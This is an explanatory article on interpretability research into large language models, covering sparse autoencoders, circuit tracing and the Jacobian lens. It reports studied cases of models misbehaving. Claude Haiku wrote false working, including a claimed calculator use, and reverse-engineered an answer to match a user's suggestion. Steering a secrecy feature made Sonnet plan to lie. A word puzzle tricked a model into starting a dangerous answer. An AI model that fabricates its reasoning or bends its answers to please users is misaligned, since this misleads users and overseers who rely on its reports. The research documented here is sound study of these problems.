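# The Economist's coverage of research into how large language models work

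## What The Economist reported, and the problem behind it

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that engineers train on text to predict what comes next, and usually train further to follow instructions. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on LLMs. An LLM's developers can read every number inside it and still not know why it gave a particular answer. Interpretability research aims to explain what happens inside these models. The Economist, a weekly newspaper based in London, has reported on this research at least twice since 2024. Other writers' accounts of those two articles link both to Anthropic, the American company that develops Claude.

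The gap in understanding comes from how engineers make these models. In ordinary software a programmer writes the rules, so somebody can usually trace a wrong result to a line of code. MYCIN, a medical program of the early 1970s that diagnosed blood infections, could list which of its hand-written rules had contributed to a diagnosis. Nobody writes the rules of an LLM. It starts out random and ends up able to write software or switch between languages. Its developers cannot say how because, as Joshua Batson, a co-author of Anthropic's research, put it, "we didn't go in there and set the knobs" (quoted in Mathew Ingram, 2025, *What can we learn from an AI's thought process?*).

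### How a network turns text into an answer

In *What Is Claude?*, a New Yorker article about Anthropic, Lewis-Kraus calls an LLM "a monumental pile of small numbers". The model converts words into numbers, does arithmetic on them and converts the results back into words. A made-up network, far smaller than any real one, is enough to show the arithmetic.

Suppose the network only has to choose between "Paris" and "Rome" as the next word after "The capital of France is". Earlier steps have reduced this text to two numbers, 0.9 and 0.2, which go to two neurons, or small units of calculation. The first neuron multiplies the numbers by its weights, 2 and −1, and adds the results to get 1.6. The second has the weights −1 and 3 and gets −0.3. Like neurons in many networks, it outputs zero when its sum is negative. The neurons' outputs for this text, 1.6 and 0, are their activations.

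Neurons that work side by side form a layer, and each layer feeds the next. Here the next layer has weights of its own and computes a score for each word:

- Paris: 1.5 × 1.6 + 0.5 × 0 = 2.4
- Rome: 0.5 × 1.6 + 2 × 0 = 0.8

A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities, about 83% for Paris and 17% for Rome.

The activations change with every input, while the weights stay the same. Training sets the weights, which begin as random numbers. The model predicts the next word of real text, and a separate algorithm shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the right word more likely. In the example, raising the weight of 1.5 to 1.53 would increase the probability of "Paris" from 83% to 84%. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, a model repeats this process trillions of times, and a large one has billions or even trillions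 of parameters, which are the weights and the other numbers that training sets.

A real LLM has parts the example leaves out. It splits text into word fragments, represents each fragment as a long list of numbers, and sends the lists through many layers. Some of these, called attention layers, carry information from one part of the text to another. All of this is still arithmetic that anyone with access to the model can record.

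Even in the tiny network, though, the record is a poor explanation. It shows that "Paris" won because the first neuron had an activation of 1.6, but not what that neuron responds to. It could be France, capital cities, or anything French, and the calculation would look the same. To find out, a researcher has to try other texts. If "The capital of Italy is" leaves the first neuron at zero and activates the second, then the first doesn't respond to capital cities in general. If a sentence about the Eiffel Tower also activates the first neuron, then it does more than help name capitals. A researcher could test two neurons this way in an afternoon, but explaining a model with billions of weights takes a whole field of research.

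Wattenberg, a Harvard researcher whom Quanta Magazine interviewed, compares the researchers' position to that of a gardener who can grow a good crop of tomatoes by watering and weeding, without knowing how the plant works. In the magazine's comparison with neuroscience, researchers have the equivalent of a perfect map of a brain and an electrode on every neuron, which no neuroscientist has ever had, but they still cannot use these to predict how a model will respond to a new prompt.

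So it is a little misleading to say that nobody understands LLMs. Ellie Pavlick of Brown University and other researchers understand the design well, as Scientific American noted, but they cannot explain what training has built within it. They still could not in autumn 2026, when *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that leading developers admit they cannot fully control their systems because they do not fully understand them.

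Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls the lack of understanding essentially unprecedented in the history of technology. Ingram finds this less strange, and points out that a surprising amount of science proceeds the same way. Medicine partly supports Ingram, since doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. Amodei's claim is easier to defend if it is about engineering, where people do not usually build a machine first and then research how it works.

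### What interpretability researchers try to do

Researchers can study a model without examining its internal workings. They can vary the prompt and see how the answers change, much as a behavioural psychologist would. They can also work out which parts of an input mattered most to the result. For image classifiers, this produces a heat map over the picture. Such heat maps showed that one system had learned to recognise photographs of horses by a copyright tag that many of them carried. The method shows what the system relied on, which is often all a user needs, but reveals little about the steps between input and result. A user can also ask an LLM how it reached its answer, but the reply may be wrong even if it is fluent.

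Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of interpretability research that tries to reverse-engineer a model's internal parts and the steps they carry out. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, coined the term. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, a review of the field by Bereska and Gavves (2024), describes its most ambitious goal as specifying a network's computation completely, perhaps in something as explicit as pseudocode, the informal outline programmers write before the program itself. The pseudocode for the invented network might be two lines long: if the text is about France, favour Paris; if it is about Italy, favour Rome. Nobody has such a complete specification for a whole LLM.

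Amodei compares the same goal to a highly accurate MRI scan that would fully reveal a model's inner workings. Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved some way from that goal. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to focus mainly on a long-term programme to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks, but that over the past year its priorities have shifted substantially towards work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Both Economist articles on record appear to cover results from the earlier programme.

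Researchers can change the numbers as well as read them, which makes the research more than guesswork. They can edit a weight, which changes the model permanently, or overwrite an activation while the model processes one prompt and see how the answer changes, if at all. They can also record an activation during one prompt and paste it into the run for another. The invented network shows what each kind of activation edit can reveal. Its figures for Italy assume that the text reaches the neurons as 0.3 and 0.8.

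| Run | First neuron | Second neuron | Paris | Rome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The capital of France is" | 1.6 | 0 | 83% | 17% |
| "The capital of Italy is" | 0 | 2.1 | 4% | 96% |
| France, first neuron set to zero | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| France, second neuron copied from the Italy run | 1.6 | 2.1 | 18% | 82% |

Setting the first neuron to zero removes the preference for Paris, so the preference depended on that neuron. Pasting in just one activation from the Italy run changes the answer to Rome, even though the text still mentions France. These edits show that the neurons causally affect the answer, whereas observation alone would have shown only that the two vary together.

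Results from real models are harder to interpret, because an experiment can locate something that matters to an answer and still mislead about how the model stores the fact behind it. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues used a version of the pasting experiment to find where a language model stores facts. They gave it prompts such as one about the location of the Space Needle, and scrambled the numbers that stood for the name so that the model could no longer answer "Seattle". Then they restored the original activations at one place in the network at a time and noted where the right answer came back. The strongest effects were in the middle layers, in the parts built from neurons like those above. Meng and colleagues concluded that facts are mainly stored there and that this is where to edit them. The second conclusion does not follow from the first. Peter Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that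 changing a fact in the layers identified by this method often worked no better than changing it in other layers.

Quanta Magazine also reports that models sometimes follow different procedures for slight variations of one task, for no apparent reason, and that some contain many separate clusters of components that all do the same thing. It reports too that when researchers switch off one part of a model, other parts may change their behaviour and take over its function, which the field calls self-repair. This makes the results of switching parts off harder to interpret. If the third row of the table had shown 83% for Paris, it would be natural to conclude that the first neuron plays no role, but that could be quite wrong, because other parts might have taken over its function.

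Researchers have nevertheless identified the procedures models use to do some simple things, such as retrieving a relevant word from earlier in a sentence or doing basic arithmetic. Wattenberg judges that the field is "well ahead of where we were five years ago". But this progress is on small, well-chosen tasks, and is still far from the complete specification that Bereska and Gavves describe.

### The Economist articles on record

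This account of The Economist's coverage relies on other people's citations and quotations. Nobody consulted the articles themselves, so the account is partial and can't support claims about their tone, length or omissions beyond what a named source reports. The newspaper may well have published more on the subject.

The earlier of the two articles is "Researchers are figuring out how large language models work", dated 11 July 2024. An online encyclopedia's entry on mechanistic interpretability cites it for one statement, that Anthropic applied sparse autoencoders to language models, and cites two academic works for the same statement. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that helps researchers break a model's activations down into recognisable concepts, a method called dictionary learning. The citation is decent evidence that the article dealt with this line of research at Anthropic,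 but it doesn't show how much space the article gave the method or how well it explained it.

The article was likely about Anthropic's work on Claude 3 Sonnet, the middle-sized model in its range at the time. On 21 May 2024, about seven weeks before the article appeared, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) noted on a blog that Anthropic had just extracted millions of understandable features from the model. A feature is a pattern of activations that appears to stand for one concept. This was the most prominent result of its kind that spring, but the citation does not identify which of Anthropic's papers the newspaper covered.

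The second article is "Researchers lift the lid on how reasoning models actually 'think'". The writer Alan Jacobs, in *two quotations from The Economist on AI*, reproduces a passage from it about cases in which Claude's written reasoning did not match the process that produced its answer. Neither Jacobs's post nor any independent source gives the article's date. Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic makes a breakthrough in opening AI's 'black box'*, reported Anthropic's announcement of the research for Fortune on 27 March 2025, and Ingram described the same behaviour from the same research a week later. The Economist's article is probably no earlier than Kahn's, judging by its content.

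Jacobs sets the passage beside one from a third Economist piece, "Can people be persuaded not to believe disinformation?", published within a few days of it. In that piece, the researcher Thomas Costello suggests that chatbots succeed where people fail because they offer rational responses and do not let emotion get the better of them. Jacobs finds the pairing comical, but the complaint is about AI researchers rather than the newspaper. Jacobs thinks many of them carry on as if models never made things up. This is a fair challenge to Costello's explanation, since a model that invents its working is an odd example of rationality. It hardly applies to the researchers in the other article, who looked for the invented working and published what they found.

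## How dictionary learning finds concepts inside a model

The simplest way to read a network is one neuron at a time, as with the invented network that chose between Paris and Rome. Researchers learned little about real language models this way. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A researcher can learn almost nothing from seeing that such a neuron is active. Attempts to get around this problem led to sparse autoencoders, the subject for which others cite The Economist's article of July 2024.

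### Why one neuron might serve several concepts

The usual explanation has been superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by representing each feature as a combination of neurons and letting the combinations overlap. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* gives a simple example in which neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean cat, 1 and 3 chair, and 2 and 3 bread. Three neurons form only three pairs, so there is no gain at that size, but 10,000 neurons form almost 50 million.

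The overlap has a cost, because one feature can look like a faint version of another. To find out when the cost is worth paying, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained tiny networks to squeeze a list of features into fewer numbers and then recover the list. Three features in two numbers is enough to show how it works. If the three are equally common and equally important, the best arrangement points them at the corners of an equilateral triangle. Call them cats, tax and rain:

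- cats: (1, 0)
- tax: (−0.5, 0.87)
- rain: (−0.5, −0.87)

A text about tax gives the activations −0.5 and 0.87 (in this model they can be negative). To recover a feature, the network multiplies each activation by the matching number in that feature's direction and adds the products. The sum is 1 for tax, allowing for rounding, and −0.5 for both cats and rain. The network then sets negative sums to zero, which removes the interference.

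| Text is about | First activation | Second activation | Cats recovered | Tax recovered | Rain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Tax | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rain | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cats and tax | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first activation alone is hard to interpret because it is −0.5 for both tax and rain. Together, the two activations perfectly identify any feature that is active by itself. The scheme fails when features are active at the same time. Two features are each recovered at half strength, and all three cancel out.

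How much this matters depends on how often it happens. If each of three features independently turns up in 1% of texts, two or more will coincide in about 3 texts out of 10,000. At 50%, they will coincide in half of all texts. Superposition therefore suits rare, or "sparse", features, and most concepts are rare. Few words in ordinary text have anything to do with Martin Luther King, an example from *Toy Models of Superposition*.

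The trained networks behaved as this reasoning predicts. Elhage and colleagues gave a network five features of unequal importance and two numbers to store them in. When the features were common, it kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, and at 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Networks without the step that turns negative numbers into zero never stored more features than they had numbers. The data were synthetic, and the researchers warned that it was very unclear which results would carry over to real networks.

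### A sparse autoencoder, step by step

If a language model uses superposition, researchers have to work out from the activations alone both the directions of the features and which features are active. In general this is impossible, because many combinations of features would add up to the same activations. It becomes feasible if only a few features are active at a time, which dictionary learning assumes.

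Researchers first run a large amount of text through the language model and record the activations at one place in it. They then train a sparse autoencoder to reproduce those activations by way of a much longer list of features. Suppose one record, from a text about cats, is (1, 0.1), and the autoencoder has already learned the three directions above. The processing goes like this:

1. The encoder multiplies the record by a set of weights for each feature and adds a fixed number, the bias. Let the weights equal the directions and the bias be −0.1. The results are 0.9 for cats, −0.51 for tax and −0.69 for rain.
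2. Negative results become zero, which leaves one active feature, cats, at 0.9.
3. The decoder multiplies each active feature by its direction and adds them up. The reconstruction is 0.9 × (1, 0), or (0.9, 0).
4. The reconstruction misses the record by 0.1 in each position.

Training tries to minimise a quantity called the loss:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

Here x is the record and x̂ is the reconstruction, so the first part is the squared error. The second part is the sparsity penalty, where fᵢ is the activation of feature i, ‖dᵢ‖ is the length of its direction (1 in this example), and λ is a number the researchers choose. With λ at 0.2, the loss is 0.1² + 0.1² + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.20.

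Cats at 1.058 plus tax at 0.115 would match the record almost exactly, but the penalty alone would then be 0.2 × 1.173, or about 0.235. So training favours the simpler reconstruction, which uses only the cats feature and leaves the stray 0.1 unexplained. Without the penalty, training would favour the closer match, and the tax feature would be active on a text about cats.

The penalty also makes autoencoders of this kind underestimate how active their features are, which researchers call shrinkage. Raising the cats feature from 0.9 to its proper value of 1, for example, would reduce the error but increase the loss to 0.21.

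In practice, the directions start out random, and training adjusts the encoder and decoder to reduce the average loss over many records. The 2023 study used 8 billion. Training produces a long list of unnamed directions, and someone still has to work out what each one stands for, if anything.

### The 2023 study of a small model

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic tried this on a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons, which was about the simplest one that nobody could yet explain. Their dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 features, and they studied one with 4,096 features most closely.

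One of its features responded to Arabic script. Arabic script made up only 0.13% of the model's training text, but 81% of the text fragments on which the feature was active, and 98% where it was strongly active. No neuron did the same job, and the closest match in activity responded to a mixture of non-English languages. When the researchers set the feature to zero, the model got worse at predicting Arabic text. This was a fair test because the autoencoder had learned only from the activations, not from their later effect on the output. The researchers also trained a second model from a different random start and found a feature that behaved almost identically (a correlation of 0.91).

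The team had picked the Arabic feature because it was easy to check. To see whether it was typical, one member scored 162 features and neurons for how well a single explanation fitted, without knowing which were which. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that the scorer could not guess at an explanation. A scorer from outside the team would have been better, but the gap is too wide to be explained by personal judgement. The team also had Claude write a description of each feature and use that description to guess which words the feature made more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% by chance.

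### The 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet

It was an open question whether a method that worked on a one-layer model would also work on a commercial one. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They recorded activations halfway through the model, in the residual stream, which is the running total to which each layer adds its output. They trained three dictionaries, of roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any one token, or word fragment.

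To label a feature, Templeton and colleagues looked at the texts that activated it most strongly. For a few features, they checked the label by having a larger model, Claude 3 Opus, grade about 1,000 activations of each on a scale from 0 (the feature is irrelevant to the text) to 3 (it cleanly identifies the text). One feature seemed to stand for the Golden Gate Bridge. Its strongest activations were nearly all on references to the bridge, while weaker ones included other San Francisco landmarks. It responded to descriptions of the bridge in several languages and to photographs of it, even though the autoencoder had learned from text alone.

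The researchers then held this feature at ten times its highest recorded value while Sonnet answered ordinary prompts, and Sonnet began to identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. They had chosen the label by looking at what activated the feature, so the feature's effect on the output was separate evidence that the label was right. But ten times the maximum is far outside the normal range, so the experiment is weaker evidence of what the feature does in an ordinary answer.

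In another test, which kept features within their normal range of values, the researchers gave Sonnet a sentence that called for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, and switched features off one at a time. Features for California and the Los Angeles Lakers mattered a good deal to the answer, although they ranked only 97th and 70th by strength of activation. A list of the most active features can therefore miss important ones, which is one reason Anthropic went on to trace how features influence each other. The researchers called the example somewhat cherry-picked.

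Templeton and colleagues also found features for deception, seeking power, flattery and biological weapons, which have attracted the most worry. They warned against reading much into these features, and distinguished "knowing about lies, being capable of lying, and actually lying". Any model that can follow the plot of *Othello* needs some representation of lying. When the researchers raised a feature for secrecy to five times its maximum, Sonnet planned, in its written reasoning, to lie to the user. This shows that the feature can produce deception, but not that Sonnet deceives people without such interference. It would matter more to know when such features become active in normal use, which the researchers left for later work. They also said they had not shown any feature to be useful for safety.

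About two weeks later, OpenAI reported a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4. So two leading companies had made the method work at commercial scale by the time The Economist's article appeared.

### What the dictionaries leave out

The reconstruction loses some information. For Sonnet, it accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations. Researchers can measure the effect of this loss by replacing the real activations with the reconstruction and seeing how much worse the model predicts text. In the one-layer model, the main dictionary caused 21% of the increase in prediction error that deleting the layer's output would have caused, and the largest dictionary caused 5.5%.

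Those figures use deleting a whole layer as the baseline, which is a very low bar. Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, proposed a harsher comparison in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024). He estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time usually made a model no better than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on GPT-4, basically agreed, and called the more flattering measure misleading. An incomplete dictionary can still be useful, but it can't support a claim that some concept is absent from the model.

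Sonnet's dictionaries lacked some concepts that the model had. Sonnet could name every London borough, but the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of them. Templeton and colleagues found that this was largely because the missing concepts were rare. A dictionary needs roughly a billion working features before it will have one for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. The largest had about 12 million working features, because 65% of its 34 million never became active on a sample of 10 million tokens. The researchers thought it quite likely that a full set would need orders of magnitude more features, and that finding them with existing methods would take much more computing power than training Sonnet had.

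The features also depend on the size of the dictionary. The smallest dictionary had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two and the largest had eleven. None of these is obviously the correct number. The researchers chose the figure of 34 million features, so it isn't a count of the concepts in Claude. The loss doesn't show which number is correct either, because it measures only accuracy and sparsity. Researchers want an explanation that people can understand, and they have no agreed way to measure that.

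### The return to neurons in 2026

All of this work assumed that neurons were unreadable, an assumption several groups challenged in 2026. In January, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reported that explanations built from neurons could be as sparse as those built from autoencoder features. On one benchmark, about 100 neurons were enough to control what a model did.

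The boldest version came in October from Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model, have one main function when each neuron's positive and negative activations are counted separately. Cammarata had helped to build the case for superposition. In 2019 Cammarata and Chris Olah found an image model that seemed to store a car feature among unrelated dog neurons, and they took this as evidence that networks store concepts wherever there is room. Cammarata now thinks they misread the finding, because no later part of the network used that combination of neurons to recover the car.

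On this view, most neurons that seem to respond to unrelated inputs have spread from one input to related ones. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and ended up responding to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might call its inputs unrelated. The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations the researcher ignores. Cammarata admits both points and calls the essay a working hypothesis.

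Goodfire's technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), is more careful. The researchers studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token to a few specialised groups of neurons, called experts. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the activations in those experts raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. Given a short description of a neuron, another model could distinguish, with 95% accuracy, a passage that activated the neuron from random text. The researchers still found some neurons that really did mix unrelated roles.

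*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellows programme, disagrees with the earlier work partly because it examines what a neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model responds to two seemingly unrelated prompts, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it adds "John". In the cases sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This doesn't rule out a neuron doing unrelated things on different occasions.

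Where one looks can't explain the whole difference, because the 2023 scoring also took output into account and the median neuron still scored 0. But that model had 512 neurons in one layer, and may have been a poor guide to large modern models.

A model would still be hard to read even if every neuron had a clear label, because it needs so many of them for each token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by a group posting as inneratom-ai (2026), measured how many neurons 23 open models need if loss may rise by no more than 2.9%, a limit taken from Goodfire. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000 because the largest model has many more neurons. Nobody could follow 286,000 neurons for each word fragment without some way of grouping them.

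The new work weakens the main argument for training a dictionary. Using neurons also avoids extra training and reconstruction error, because they are already part of the model. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that selected neurons could steer a model about as well as trained methods, but usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

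The new results don't invalidate the experiments on Sonnet either. Turning up the Golden Gate Bridge feature changed Sonnet's answers, whether or not superposition correctly describes how the model stores concepts. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), published in June, still described sparse autoencoders as a valuable tool. The warning about lying applies to neurons as well as features, because a neuron that clearly stands for deception would be no better evidence that the model deceives anyone than a feature would.

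## How researchers trace a model's steps, and when its own account is false

A list of features shows which concepts are active in a model, but not how one leads to another. In March 2025 Anthropic published a method for linking features, along with experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model it had released in October 2024. The Economist passage that Jacobs quotes appears to describe one of these experiments.

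### From a list to a graph

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) first build a more readable copy of the model, called the replacement model. The copy uses transcoders, which learn features that predict the output of a layer of neurons from its input. These features can therefore stand in for the neurons, which a sparse autoencoder's features cannot do because they only reproduce the activations it receives. Each transcoder feature reads from a single layer and can add to the output of that layer and every later one. The researchers trained 30 million of these features for Haiku.

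The copy is rough. On an 18-layer test model, the best version chose the same next token as the original for 50% of the test prompts, which excluded easy ones. The researchers therefore correct the copy for each prompt they want to study. They add back the difference between its activations and the real ones, and they reuse the original's attention patterns, which determine which parts of the text the model takes information from. The corrected copy then gives exactly the original's output for that prompt, but this is no evidence that its steps are right, because the corrections guarantee a match even if the steps differ.

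The next stage is the attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others on the way to one answer. Each arrow in it has a value, the first feature's activation multiplied by the weight of the connection. One of Anthropic's prompts was "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". With invented numbers, part of its graph might look like this:

| From | To | Activation × weight | Contribution |
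|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | Texas | 2 × 0.5 | 1 |
| capital | say a capital | 1 × 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Texas | say Austin | 1 × 0.9 | 0.9 |
| say a capital | say Austin | 0.8 × 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Dallas | say Austin | 2 × 0.1 | 0.2 |

The contributions to "say Austin", a feature that makes the word "Austin" more likely, add up to 1.5. Most of that comes through Texas, which suggests that the model first identifies the state, then its capital. A little comes directly from Dallas, a shortcut that the real graph also contained.

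Real graphs can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt. Software removes the least influential parts, which typically leaves a tenth of the features and other points and loses a fifth of the explained behaviour. Hundreds of points and tens of thousands of arrows can still remain, so the researchers sort the important points into labelled groups by hand.

Because the graph describes the copy, the researchers have to test it on the original. In the invented graph, setting Texas to zero should reduce "say Austin" from 1.5 to 0.6. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues ran such tests on Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected "say a capital". When the team replaced the Texas features with California features from a prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento". The changed answer is better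 evidence than the effects on other features, because the team's editing method guarantees that some of those effects will agree with the graph but doesn't guarantee the answer.

### Planning a rhyme

In another experiment, the researchers gave Haiku the opening line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected Haiku, which writes one token at a time, to look for a rhyme only when it reached the last word, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025).

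Suppressing the "rabbit" features at the line break made Haiku end the line with "habit". Adding a feature for "green" produced a line that ended in "green", which made sense but no longer rhymed. When the researchers made the same edits anywhere else, the last word did not change.

The "rabbit" features also affected the words in between. They promoted "like", which set up the comparison with a rabbit, and when the researchers suppressed them, Haiku instead used a word that led to "habit". This is the best reason to call the behaviour planning, because a mere early guess at the last word would not have changed the words before it.

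In a random sample of 25 poems, adding a feature for "rabbit" or "green" made the line end with that word 70% of the time. This figure measures how well the edit works but is weak evidence of how often Haiku plans. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. In the others, either Haiku had not planned or the replacement model had no feature for the word.

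### The sum Claude could not do

A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before or alongside its answer. It is faithful to the extent that it matches the process that produced the answer. The Economist passage in *two quotations from The Economist on AI* makes two claims about Claude's faithfulness in maths. If a question is too hard, Claude will "spit out random numbers and move on". If the user suggests an answer, Claude will pick numbers that lead to it, even when the suggestion is wrong.

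Lindsey and colleagues tested both situations with cos(23423), which Haiku can't calculate directly. In the first, Haiku wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had no access to one. The attribution graph showed no sign of a calculation, so the researchers concluded that Haiku was probably guessing. They called this bullshitting, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of making something up without regard for whether it is true. They could not rule out a calculation that their method had missed. Haiku may also have favoured some digits over others, since the cosine of a random angle is more often near 1 or −1 than near 0. The phrase "random numbers" is therefore slightly stronger than the evidence supports.

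In the second example, the user claimed to have worked out by hand that the answer was 4. The problem required multiplying the cosine by 5, so the cosine had to be 0.8 to give 4, and Haiku wrote 0.8. (The true value is about 0.76 if the angle is in radians, which would give 3.8.) In the graph, the 0.8 came from the user's 4 and the 5 that Haiku was about to multiply by. Haiku had worked backwards from the user's answer and presented the 0.8 as a step towards it.

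The interventions support this reading. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved Haiku away from 0.8. When the researchers suggested other answers, its working consistently ended at those instead. A suggestion alone did not produce false working on an easier problem that needed the square root of 0.64. There the graph showed Haiku computing the square root of 64, and it reached the right answer whatever the user suggested, though with some second-guessing.

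The passage's second claim is accurate for this case, but it makes the behaviour sound more general than the experiment can show. In the passage, the user suggests that the answer "might be 4", which puts less pressure on the model than claiming to have worked it out. The passage also describes what Claude "will" do, whereas Anthropic's summary reports that Claude does this "sometimes". Lindsey and colleagues present their cases as existence proofs, which show that something can happen but not how often. They acknowledge that the example is somewhat artificial and that they had a clear guess about the result beforehand. They also couldn't explain why Haiku used the suggestion, because their method doesn't trace what causes the attention patterns.

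Haiku's account of its own working can be wrong even when nobody suggests an answer. To add 36 and 59, it used one pathway to estimate that the sum was near 92 and another to work out that the last digit was 5, then combined the results to get 95. When asked how it had done this, Haiku described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. The researchers point out that a model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text but learns to do arithmetic separately, so its explanation may not match its method.

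Jacobs, who also complains about made-up answers, thinks it is wrong to call LLMs rational, irrational or emotional, because they only pass on the rationality and emotion of the people whose writing they learned from. Haiku's explanation of how it added the numbers fits this view well, since it was a human explanation that didn't apply to Haiku. The addition itself fits less well, because Haiku didn't follow the method it had read about.

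Some of the paper's psychological language can also be defended. In the cosine case, "motivated reasoning" refers to a pathway from the user's suggestion to the working, and the evidence for that pathway does not depend on whether Haiku has motives. The publicity is harder to defend, because a title about tracing a model's "thoughts" invites the reading that Jacobs objects to.

### How often the method works

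Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even in these the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Anthropic says a person needs a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of only tens of words. But modern models can write thousands of words of reasoning before they answer.

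A graph also can't show why something didn't happen, because it includes only active features. In one experiment, a word puzzle tricked Haiku into starting a dangerous answer, which it broke off after a sentence. The graph did not show why Haiku hadn't refused at once, so the researchers had to compare it with graphs of other prompts to form a hypothesis, which they then tested.

The conclusion that Haiku did no calculation for the cosine is weak, because a graph with these gaps can't show that something is absent. The conclusion that it worked backwards is much stronger, because it depends on a pathway that the researchers found and then disrupted.

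### Words the model does not write

In July 2026 Anthropic described another way to find steps that a model leaves out of its answer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* looks for activations that the model is in a position to put into words, whether or not it does so. Its tool, the Jacobian lens, rests on one quantity for each layer:

J = average of (change in final-layer activations ÷ small change in this layer's activations)

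The average covers a thousand prompts and all later positions in each text, so it reflects what the activations generally make the model likely to output, now or later, rather than their effect in one particular text. Multiplying a new set of activations by J converts them into the form the final layer uses. The model's last step then turns the result into scores for words, and the researchers look at the highest-scoring words.

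Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the lens at the middle layers, though it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 such two-step questions, swaps produced the answer that matched the new pattern 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in Haiku 4.5.

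The "spider" pattern might have partly encoded "8", in which case the swap would not show that the model works in steps. To check, the researchers compared swaps of the intermediate concept with swaps of the answer. The intermediate swaps took effect at earlier layers, as expected if the model identifies the animal first.

The patterns the lens finds accounted for only 6–7% of the variation in the activations the researchers isolated for a concept. Yet swapping those patterns for another concept's put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest of the activations. The researchers compare these patterns to the global workspace, a neuroscience theory that a small amount of information becomes available to many processes in the brain at once. They take no position on whether models have experiences.

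Much of what a model does bypasses this workspace. The researchers showed Sonnet a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the workspace. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, Sonnet then named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that removing the workspace's most active patterns left Claude fluent but reduced its multi-step reasoning to almost nothing.

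In the most telling experiment for chains of thought, researchers asked Sonnet to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting. The lens showed "nine" and then, at later layers, "seven", while Sonnet wrote only the sentence. A model's text can therefore be unrelated to a calculation it is doing at the same time.

*J-Space* (2026), an explainer published a week later, remarked that people had already heard several claims of reading an LLM's mind. The repetition has some value here, because the new tool also found planned rhymes, in a different model. Sonnet had planned to end a line with "coming fight", and swapping "fight" for "light" changed the ending to "morning light", so the word before the rhyme changed too. But the lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its results are mostly noise in the first third of the layers.

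### The dispute over written reasoning

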